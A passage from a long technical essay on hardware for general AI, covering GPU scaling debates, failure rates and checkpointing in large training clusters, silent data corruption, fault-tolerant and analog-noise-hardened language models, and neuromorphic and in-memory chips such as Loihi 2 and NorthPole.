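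2. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then they have improved through features that work only once, such as HBM and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and these are now used up.
3. Better racks and data centres still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Each equal step in a model's ability takes several times as much computing as the one before. While GPUs improved exponentially, the cost of a step stayed about the same. Now the cost rises exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
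5. A true AGI would also have to do physical work, and the data needed to train robots for it is too expensive to collect.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu mainly argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, reach only about 20% utilisation, and running a model often reaches less than 10%. Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had not yet produced any on clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs.

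Dettmers and Fu disagree partly about what counts as AGI. Dettmers requires physical work, while Fu's examples are digital, such as helping experts write fast GPU programs. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) describes their podcast debate in January 2026. Both considered AI agents already valuable, and Dettmers advised people to use them "or be left behind".

The disagreement over the size of the software gains is more technical, and the gains can be estimated. Epoch AI's fit to measured runs suggests that chips can reach about 65% of their peak when they read prompts, which is similar work to training. Raising utilisation from 20% to 65% would give a factor of 3.3. Training in four bits instead of eight would give another factor of two on Rubin, if it works as well. The combined gain would be a factor of 6.5, somewhat less than the tenfold gain that Together AI promises but equal to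 more than seven years of efficiency growth at the usual rate.

Fu's figure for running models is less encouraging than it looks, because memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text, and better software cannot raise a chip's peak bandwidth. Software can use more of that peak, since Epoch AI's fit gives a utilization of only 30%, and it can fill the idle arithmetic units with larger batches or drafted tokens.

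These software gains are also one-off, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. This limit supports Dettmers's general argument, though the gains would postpone the end of scaling by several years.

The step from slower hardware progress to "no AGI" is the weakest part of the essay, because it assumes that today's chips are not enough. A single Rubin chip peaks at 35 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient for a brain's work. If that estimate is roughly right, a halt in chip progress would not rule out general AI, though it would make it more expensive to develop and limit the number of copies.

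### The predictions after a year

Dettmers wrote that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". That prediction was wrong as stated, because Rubin has 2.3 times the four-bit arithmetic of the GB300 and 2.4 times the bandwidth, for about 1.3 times the power. However, Dettmers did expect better HBM, so the bandwidth gain is not evidence against him. Some of the other gains also look smaller. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists NVIDIA's claimed increases in arithmetic, which range from 1.6 to 5 times. The slow growth at 16 bits also fits the view that the chips have relied on lower precision to improve.

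NVIDIA claims much larger gains for complete racks, with up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 and a tenth of the cost per token. These are NVIDIA's projections for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at high speed. The chip's specifications are 2.4 to 3.5 times those of the GB200, and it uses more power, so most of the tenfold gain would have to come from software, the links between chips and the choice of test. If customers get close to that gain, rack-level improvements were not running out in 2026. The reported delay of Kyber suggests that further improvements will be harder.

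The models also kept improving. Kimi K3, with nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2.6, scored three times as high as GPT-5.5 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. Scaling had clearly not stopped, though we cannot tell from such results how much of the improvement came from more computing rather than better training methods.

Bigger clusters do not guarantee better models. Lockwood (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5 in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. OpenAI trained it on a huge new supercomputer and withdrew it about five months after its release. Lockwood says this was because the model wasn't very good. Another possible explanation is that the hardware for serving such models was scarce. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that companies cannot use new hardware to serve a larger flagship model until they have enough of it for all the users.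 If so, the size of the models on sale depends on the chips that companies installed a year or more earlier, as Fu's argument implies.

Rubin has not yet had much influence. NVIDIA now ships over 1,000 Rubin racks a month, with a combined peak of 2.5×10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would take about 17 months to match all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Developers cannot have trained many of 2026's models on Rubin, so its effect will show mainly in 2027's models. That is also the last year Dettmers gave for scaling.

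Dettmers's prediction has held up best for physical work. A large new dataset made Figure's Helix 2.5 much better at chores in unfamiliar homes, so robot data can be collected, and more of it helps. But the robot still fails at nearly half of its tasks, so it is far from doing everything a person can do with their hands.

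## Hardware faults, and models that can tolerate them

The calculations so far assume that every chip works. In practice, chips break down, slow down and occasionally return wrong results, so a general AI needs spare hardware and a way to detect errors. If a model could tolerate some errors, its chips could also run at a lower voltage and use less energy.

### Why large machines fail often

Suppose that a machine stops whenever any of its parts fails, and that the parts fail independently of each other. Then:

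mean time between failures = mean time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so in a cluster with 100,000 such links, one fails about every 26 minutes.

Most published failure records come from training. The GPUs in a training run combine their results after every step, so one failure usually stops all of them. The best-known record is from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and the GPUs still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

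Newer records show that the interruption rate can vary between training jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if each server holds eight GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a smaller South Korean cluster, where 480 new B200s trained a model in late 2025. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier figure from Meta for jobs on 1,024 GPUs.

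| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Meta jobs (*TrainMover*) | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| South Korean cluster, 2025 (Lablup) | 480 | 56 hours | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 (Meta) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Later Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Estimate for a larger job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

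The last column varies tenfold between rows, so failures depend on more than the number of GPUs. One reason is that new hardware fails more often until engineers have fixed its early problems. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of about 2,000 newly designed accelerators, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July.

At the same failure rate per GPU as the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes but do not explain the difference. The larger cluster spans several buildings, so its additional network equipment may be part of the reason.

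Failures are also concentrated in a few servers. Three of the 63 servers in the South Korean cluster accounted for more than half of all absences from training runs. Operators set some of these servers aside because they were slow, which can be worse than a breakdown because a slow GPU raises no error but makes all the others wait. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs where slowdowns affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by an average of 35%.

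### How often to save

After a failure, a training run restarts from its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. Frequent saving takes time, but rare saving means that more work is lost in each failure. If a save takes δ, the run saves at intervals of T, and failures come every M on average, then the share of time lost is about:

lost share = δ/T + T/(2M)

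The second term is T/(2M) because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

T = √(2 × δ × M)

In Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval between saves was √(2 × 18 × 202,320), or about 2,700 seconds (45 minutes), and saving that often would have lost 1.3% of the time. For most of the run, the operators saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), by the developers of Ling-1T, derives the same formula. They saved that model, which has a trillion weights, every 48 minutes.

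The formula ignores restart time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) includes it, but for Lablup's cluster this lengthens the best interval by less than a minute. The restarts themselves matter more. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average, which is about 1% of the time if failures come every 56 hours. If they came every 18 minutes, the run would fail again before it finished loading.

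Salpekar and colleagues cut the restart time to 10 minutes on about 100,000 GPUs, but that still left only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. They then divided the GPUs into replicas, groups of several thousand that each hold the whole model and train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue. The returning replica copies the current weights from the others and contributes nothing in its first step, after which all the replicas have the same weights. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256, where they found no significant loss.

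Google uses a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training continues at about 97% of full speed while a failed group of chips recovers, and each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

### Keeping one general AI running

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K2.6 fits on two accelerators with 288 GB of memory each. At one interruption per 9.5 GPU-years, the pair would fail about once every five years. A provider running 100,000 copies would lose one every 25 minutes, but the others would keep running.

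Spreading a model over more chips to make it faster also makes it fail more often. A model that needs all 72 GPUs in a rack would stop about every 48 days. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where one failed GPU can make its whole tightly linked group unusable.

If the weights do not change in use, any other copy of the model can take over after a fault, but it needs the AI's conversation, notes and progress on the task. This text is small, but the keys and values that Kimi K2.6 stores for 128,000 tokens take up 4.5 GB. A spare pair of GB300s could recompute them from the text in about 1.3 seconds, at 65% of peak speed. If the first machine had already copied them to the spare, the spare could continue almost at once. An agent also needs a record of its actions, or its replacement might send the same payment twice. An AI that learned on the job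 would have to save its changed weights as well.

Saving an agent's state also helps when the agent itself makes a mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a rule for how often to check an agent's work and save it, which is close to the Young–Daly formula:

steps between checks ≈ √(cost of a check × average steps between mistakes)

The factor of 2 is missing because a failed check means repeating all the steps since the previous check, while a hardware failure loses only half an interval of work on average. If an agent makes a mistake every 100 steps and a check takes as long as one step, the agent should check its work about every ten steps.

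The share of time that a machine is working is called its availability:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a server fails about once every 10,400 hours. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days and recovering from a software fault takes three hours. If 78% of failures are in hardware and each of those takes three days to repair, the average repair time is 57 hours.

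| Setup | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 99.5% | 47 hours |
| Two servers, both needed | 98.9% | 95 hours |
| Two servers, either one enough | 99.997% | 15 minutes |

The last row assumes that the servers fail independently and that switching between them takes no time. But a power cut or a faulty software update could stop both at once, and switching does take time. A ten-second switch once a year would hardly change the total, but a robot that needs 50 commands a second would miss 500. Avoiding that gap would require both servers to compute every command, which doubles the energy used.

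### Wrong results without a warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result and gives no sign of it. The cause is often a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy AI workloads can expose such defects. Accelerators protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the chip can find and repair a wrong one, but much of the arithmetic circuitry has no such protection.

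Silent corruption caused six of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate of one case every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's later training job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

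*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's finding that silent data corruption affects about one machine in 1,000. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that, in checks on training workloads, defective AI accelerators had a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every six weeks. Together, these figures imply about one wrong output every 23 days on Llama 3's 2,048 servers. The observed rate was more than twice as high, which is fairly close for such a rough calculation.

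For a single general AI, the risk is therefore small unless it runs on a defective machine, where errors will recur. A wrong result during training can spread to every GPU and remain in the weights, while one that occurs when the model is in use may spoil only one answer.

The usual way to find a silent error is to repeat the calculation. When a training step looks suspicious, Google's software immediately runs it again and compares checksums (short summaries of the results) from each chip. In earlier training runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours. Meta runs the same short training job on many servers and looks for one whose result differs. This works only if healthy servers give identical results every time, so Meta has to switch off some of the software's speed optimisations for the test.

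Repeating every computation would double the work, so some methods check for signs of errors instead. *TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes part of the attention step and checks for abnormal growth in the numbers that pass between layers. In tests on two small models, it caught 63% and 71% of deliberately inserted errors, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught about 42% of errors that affected ten numbers and 82% of those that affected 100,000. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes checking each update to the weights and repeating the last step if the update looks harmful.

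### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

If two machines disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With three machines, the system can take the majority answer. If each machine is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%.

But some part has to count the votes, and if it also fails 1% of the time, the final error rate is back to about 1%. The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in 1956 with a design that keeps several copies of each value and compares them with several unreliable voters, so the result doesn't depend on any single part. An error in one voter produces one wrong copy, which the next round of voting corrects.

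This works only if the parts' failure rate is below a threshold, above which voting adds errors faster than it removes them. Below the threshold, a computer can run a calculation of any length with any desired reliability, and the number of parts needed per step grows only slowly with the length of the calculation. The threshold is about 9% for one common type of logic gate. Quantum error correction also relies on a threshold.

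Von Neumann's method does not work well for small random deviations, known as analog noise. Voting can remove a clear error entirely, but averaging *n* noisy values only divides the noise by √*n*, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 copies. The brain has both clear errors and analog noise. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a synapse fails to transmit about half the time, and that the noise in a neuron's output is about as large as the average signal.

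Zlokapa and colleagues based their solution on grid cells, neurons that track an animal's location. As the animal moves, each group of these cells repeats its activity after a fixed distance, which differs between groups. A single group therefore gives the position only within that distance, much as a clock gives the time only within a 12-hour period.

As a simplified example, a position along a 105-metre corridor can be stored as its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. Position 52 is stored as 1, 2 and 3, and no other whole-metre position in the corridor has the same remainders. If we add a fourth remainder, after division by 11, any error in a single remainder gives a combination that matches no position in the corridor. With more remainders, we can also tell which one is wrong.

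Zlokapa and colleagues proved that neural networks can use such a code to compute reliably, even if the error-correcting neurons are also noisy. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires about the same number of additional remainders. With ten different spacings, each repeated 3,000 times, the network tolerates noise nearly three times the brain's level and synapses that fail 70% of the time. Real neurons are therefore reliable enough for the method, though nobody has shown that the brain uses it.

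The design in this proof uses about 30,000 encoded values where an ordinary chip uses one logic gate, so the proof does not make unreliable hardware practical for AI. Even very efficient neurons could lose their advantage at that ratio.

### Training a model to expect faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, two of whom worked on that proof, tried a different approach. They trained language models on simulated faulty hardware to find out whether the models would learn to tolerate errors with less overhead.

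They simulated a chip that runs at a low voltage and detects its own errors. It would work like this:

1. The chip computes each output by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total.
2. It also computes with the numbers' remainders. For 17 × 23, the remainders after division by 7 are 3 and 2, so the product must have a remainder of 6. The correct answer, 391, does. If the chip produces 395, the remainder is 3, which reveals the error.
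3. After every four products, the chip checks the total in this way. If the check fails, it discards those four products and continues from the previous total.

An error of any size becomes a missing contribution, which does much less damage than a huge wrong number. Carrying the remainders makes the arithmetic circuits only a few per cent larger in a 12-bit example. Correcting the errors on the chip could take more circuitry than the arithmetic itself, so the model has to compensate for them instead.

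McCourt and colleagues simulated these faults on ordinary GPUs by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero, each with a probability *p* that ranged from 0 to 0.2. They used 40,000 GPU-hours to train models of sixteen sizes, from 8 million to 930 million weights, on web text. A fault-hardened model is trained with the same rate of random faults that will occur in use.

The useful capacity of a fault-hardened model with N weights is η/N, where η is the number of weights in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well on perfect hardware. If a fault-hardened model has a billion weights but only matches an ordinary model with 400 million, its useful capacity is 0.4, and the other 60% of its weights are in effect used to tolerate faults.

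As the models grew, useful capacity first fell and then recovered. In an ordinary model, each doubling in size removes about the same fraction of the avoidable prediction error. In a small fault-hardened model, each doubling removes less, so the model falls further behind. But the benefit of each doubling increases with size, and eventually the model starts to catch up. With unlimited training data, the formula is:

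ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n², where n = ln(N ÷ 40 million)

Here c₀ sets the loss of capacity at 40 million weights, c₁ measures how much less a model of that size gains from growth, and c₂ measures how quickly the gain increases. All three depend on the fault rate. For large models, the n² term outweighs the others. Capacity is lowest at 40 million × e^(c₁ ÷ 2c₂) weights and rises beyond that. The full formula has one more term, which was too small to measure in these experiments.

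McCourt and colleagues infer that the models learn an efficient error-correcting code. If the models tolerated faults simply by storing copies, the useful share of their capacity should keep falling towards zero as they grow. In an efficient code, like that of the grid cells, redundancy takes up a fixed share of capacity. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet found such a code inside the models. McCourt and colleagues have published the weights so that others can look for one.

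The recovery also depends on how the models were trained. The ten smaller sizes trained on up to 320 tokens per weight, but the six largest, which matter most for the recovery, trained on at most 20, so the curve for unlimited data relies on a fitted correction. McCourt and colleagues used the same standard training settings throughout, although better tuning improved the large models slightly. If the standard settings held back large ordinary models more than large fault-hardened ones, the recovery would look stronger than it is.

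### Why ordinary models collapse

Models trained without faults are very fragile. When McCourt and colleagues ran such models with faults, more training could make their predictions worse.

A likely reason is that ordinary models depend on a few unusually large weights, and a fault in one of them can turn the output into nonsense. McCourt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of similarly outsized features grew during training. A fault-hardened model cannot rely on any one weight, because that weight is often missing during training.

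The faults damage an ordinary model's predictions in two ways. They make the model less certain, so it spreads probability over more possible next tokens. Software could correct this by rescaling the scores. The faults also change which tokens the model favours, which rescaling cannot undo. Fault-hardened models lost almost no capacity to this second effect until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in their training. However, that test averaged each prediction over 1,000 random sets of faults, whereas a real chip would produce its answer from just one.

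### How much energy this could save

McCourt and colleagues suggest that fault-hardened models on future hardware could be orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than today's systems. At half of today's voltage, each operation would take a quarter as much energy. If useful capacity were 0.5, the model would need twice as many weights and about twice as many operations, so it would use about half as much energy for arithmetic.

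The larger model would also have to fetch twice as many weights. When Llama 3.1 70B generates text for one user, fetching weights takes most of the energy, so a fault-hardened version would use almost twice as much energy as the original. If 100 users shared each fetch, the fault-hardened version would use roughly 35 to 40% less than the original. Larger savings would require a lower voltage, a higher useful capacity or more efficient memory.

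The experiment also left several parts of the problem out:

- **Hardware:** all the faults were simulated, and each block failed independently. Real faults can be related. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million hours of simulator time to study how faults spread through a data-centre GPU, and describes errors that flip several bits or affect groups of calculations that run together.
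- **Fault-free operations:** only the main matrix products had faults. They account for over 99% of the arithmetic in large models, but the other steps would still need reliable circuits.
- **Training cost:** fault-hardened models need more training data to reach the same quality, and the extra amount grows with the fault rate and the length of training.
- **Size:** the largest model had about 10^9 weights, and leading models have a thousand times as many or more.

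The main uncertainty is whether fault tolerance holds as models grow. Because text is partly unpredictable, every language model has a minimum error that greater size cannot remove. If faults raise this minimum even slightly, a large enough fault-hardened model will stop improving while ordinary models continue to improve, and its useful capacity will fall towards zero. The models in the experiment were too small to show whether this happens. McCourt and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that below some fault rate, useful capacity stays above a fixed level at any size.

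They estimate that testing models with about 10^11 weights would take 10^26 FLOP, or about 100 million GPU-hours. This is 2,500 times as much computing time as their own experiment took, and too much for a university. The 1,000 Rubin racks that NVIDIA ships in a month could do it in about three weeks at 16 bits and 20% utilisation, so a large AI company could afford the test if it expected big savings.

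Fault-hardening would not help with most of the failures in Meta's clusters. A model that tolerates missing products still stops when its server loses power, so it needs checkpoints and spare hardware, like any other model.

### Models for noisy analog chips

Some analog chips store each weight as an electrical conductance and multiply by passing currents through it. They lose almost no multiplication results, but every weight is slightly wrong because the chip cannot set the conductance exactly.

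Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, adapted two existing language models to tolerate hardware errors: Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 1B. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy of it to match the original's predictions while random noise disturbed the copy's weights. This training used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training. For Phi-3-mini, it took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs, or about 22,000 GPU-hours.

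The models ran in simulation, with noise measured on a real 64-core analog chip. The table shows average scores across nine tests, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Without noise | With noise, not adapted | With noise, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, nine tests | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, nine tests | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
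| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

The training recovered about half of the average loss, leaving the models roughly as good as versions with four-bit weights. Limiting the size of the largest weights helped even more than adding noise during training. This fits McCourt and colleagues' explanation that outsized weights make ordinary models fragile, but the main reason here was that the chip stores small weights more accurately when its range does not have to include very large ones.

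Noise can also weaken a model's safety training. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise and 73% with it. The adapted version refused 81% with noise.

Büchel and colleagues' task was easier than McCourt and colleagues' in some ways. They used digital circuits for the attention calculations. Most of the noise they modelled arises when the chip stores the weights, and it then stays the same, while McCourt and colleagues' faults changed with every text. On the other hand, Büchel and colleagues started from models that were already trained, which takes much less computation than training new ones.

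Experiments of this kind have mostly used models with 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). A few have used larger models. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40% on nine tests under simulated noise, and 60% after a small add-on was trained. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) train such add-ons for models of up to 8 billion weights, and also allow for errors that the analog hardware makes during training.

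How a model generates text may also affect how well it tolerates hardware faults. A standard language model cannot revise a token it has already generated, so one wrong token can cause errors in everything that follows. Diffusion models may correct such errors in later passes. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, simulated both kinds of model with noise measured on real chips, and found that additional passes brought the diffusion models' noisy results closer to their noise-free ones. Each additional pass takes time, so a system with a deadline can run only a limited number of them.

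## Neuromorphic, in-memory, photonic and probabilistic chips

When a model generates text for one user, an ordinary accelerator spends most of its time and energy fetching weights from memory. Several less conventional chips avoid most of this fetching by keeping every weight next to the circuit that uses it. Some also skip calculations whose inputs are zero, and others replace digital arithmetic with electric currents, light or thermal noise.

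### How a spiking chip works

Neuromorphic chips imitate nervous tissue, and many of them communicate by spikes. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is a good example. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, describe a chip with 120 small processors. Each one simulates up to 8,192 neurons and has its own memory for their states and weights. The chip works in time steps:

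1. Each processor updates its neurons. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a neuron fires when the total of its inputs reaches a threshold.
2. When a neuron fires, its processor sends a short message to every processor that holds a neuron on the receiving end. Neurons that do not fire send nothing.
3. The receiving processors look up the weights of those connections in their own memory and add them to the neurons' totals.
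4. When all the processors have finished, they start the next step together.

A simple spike carries no number, so step 3 needs only additions. Loihi 2 can also attach a number of up to 32 bits to a spike. The receiving processor then multiplies that number by the weight, as in an ordinary neural network, but the chip still sends nothing for zeros.

### A sparse layer and a dense one

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a million weights. An ordinary accelerator usually does all one million multiplications, even if most of the inputs are zero. A spiking chip does 1,000 additions for each input that fires, so if 2% of the inputs fire, it does 20,000 additions.

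Intel says Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, can perform 380 trillion of these operations a second and draws at most 2,600 watts. That is about 7 picojoules (pJ) per operation, including the memory access. The table's accelerator figures are based on assumed energies of 40 pJ to fetch a byte from HBM and 1 pJ for the arithmetic, both within the published ranges.

| Energy for one pass through the layer, in microjoules | 2% of inputs active | 20% active | All active |
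|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking chip, weights beside the processors | 0.14 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Spiking chip, weights in HBM | 0.84 | 8.4 | 42 |
| Accelerator, one request | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Accelerator, 100 requests sharing each fetch | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The spiking chip uses less energy than a busy accelerator only if fewer than a fifth of the inputs are active. If the spiking chip's weights are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit falls to about 3%.

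Even that is too favorable to the spiking chip. A neuron that can only fire or stay silent may need several time steps to convey one number, and ten steps at 2% use as much energy as one step at 20%. The table also leaves out the power a chip draws while idle.

Even when every input is active and there is only one user, the spiking chip uses a sixth of the accelerator's energy. In that case the saving comes entirely from where the memory is placed, and a chip that doesn't use spikes can place its memory the same way.

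### The largest spiking machines

| | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2.6 kW |
| Dresden's SpiNNaker2 machine (35,000 chips) | about 5 billion | about 5 trillion | 70 to 175 kW, chips only |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 20 W |

Hala Point is the size of a microwave oven. The brain has 75 times as many neurons, and 75 Hala Points would draw up to 195 kilowatts. The gap in synapses is much larger, at 780 to 7,800 times, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron at full capacity. Matching the brain's synapse count would take 2 to 20 megawatts. A machine that matched both counts might still not be intelligent, since, as Katti and colleagues warn, nobody knows which features of the brain are essential to intelligence.

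Dresden University of Technology's SpiNNaker2 machine went into operation in April 2025 with over five million processor cores, according to the university's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). In the abstract for NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), the developers say they expect it to simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. The table's other figures for the machine are the chip's specifications in Neural Loop's *SpiNNaker 2* multiplied by 35,000.

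Each SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 million synapses but only 19 megabytes of on-chip memory, so most of the weights must be stored in 2 gigabytes of separate memory. This allows more synapses per neuron than Loihi 2 has, but loses part of the energy saving. The cores are small general-purpose processors, and the chip's makers told The Next Platform (*Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*) that the design does not restrict users to spiking neurons.

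The company that sells the chip changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity in October 2026. It has installed a machine with 4,320 chips and a total of 656,640 cores at a German supercomputing centre, according to Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (2026). The company says it has built 70,000 chips and has 30 customers (Peddie, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, 2026). It now describes its product as "sparse computing" and is moving into running AI models, a much larger market than brain simulation.

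Mammoth Times' *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026) says that Intel released Loihi 3 in January 2026, with 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses on one chip. At one byte per synapse, that would take 64 gigabytes of on-chip memory, more than Cerebras fits on a whole wafer. The synapse count is almost certainly wrong, and I would not rely on the rest of its account without confirmation from Intel.

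### A language model on Loihi 2

Standard language models are poorly suited to spiking chips, because nearly all their inputs are active and attention has to store more keys and values with each token. Abreu and colleagues therefore used a model designed to avoid matrix multiplication. It has 370 million weights, and those in its main layers are −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale. About 35% of these are zero. Multiplying by a weight therefore becomes an addition, a subtraction or no operation, with the scale applied separately. Instead of using attention, each layer updates a fixed-size summary with each token.

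They put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip and measured its speed and energy use with a single user. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication-free, 370 million weights, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.41 J |
| The same model on an H100 | 13 to 14 | 9.8 to 10.1 J |
| Standard model, 370 million weights, on an H100 | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 J |
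| Qwen2.5, 500 million weights, on a Jetson Orin Nano | 13 to 15 | 0.79 to 1.2 J |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer that draws up to 15 watts, and used about half the energy. Loihi 2's speed and energy use also stayed the same regardless of the text's length. It outperformed the Jetson at processing prompts too, but the H100 processed long texts up to 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy.

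The H100 results for writing are a poor measure of the chip, because it was running far below its capacity. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports an H100 writing 406 tokens a second for one user with a model eight times as large. That test used software better suited to the chip and stored each weight in four bits instead of 16. Even at its full 700 watts, that H100 would have used about 1.7 joules per token, or roughly half as much energy per weight as Loihi 2.

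Both baselines used 16-bit numbers, which few people would choose for a small computer. Four-bit weights would have helped the Jetson considerably. Qwen2.5 also scored higher on six language tests, averaging 51.1 compared with 39.6 for the matrix-multiplication-free model, although Abreu and colleagues attribute this mainly to Qwen2.5's better training.

Loihi 2 could also use less energy. From measurements of a single chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated only 0.06 joules per token, a seventh of what the full system used. While one block works on a token, the other 23 chips sit idle but still draw power. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the system close to their estimate.

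Size is a more serious problem. The experiment left out the layer that turns the model's output into scores for each token, which would take seven more chips. At 31 chips per 370 million weights, a model with Kimi K2.6's trillion weights would need about 84,000 chips, or 73 Hala Points.

### NorthPole's local memory

IBM's research chip NorthPole has a brain-like memory layout but doesn't use spikes. Its 256 cores do ordinary arithmetic with two-, four- or eight-bit numbers, and most of its 224 megabytes of memory is spread among them. The cores can read this memory at a combined 13 TB per second, about four times the H100's memory bandwidth, although NorthPole is made with an older, 12-nanometre process. According to The Next Platform, NorthPole processed 25 times as many pictures per joule on an image-recognition test as NVIDIA's V100, a chip of similar size made with a similar process.

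Appuswamy and colleagues ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 layers had its own card, and the output layer used the other two. A token's data passed from card to card while the weights stayed in place, as in the Cerebras system. The model served 28 users at once, with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output for each.

The GPUs ran the same model with vLLM and four-bit weights but did the arithmetic in 16 bits, because no suitable four-bit software existed for them, while NorthPole used four bits for nearly everything.

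| Hardware | Requests at once | Time per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42 |
| One H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.6 |
| One H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 |
| One A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 8.0 |
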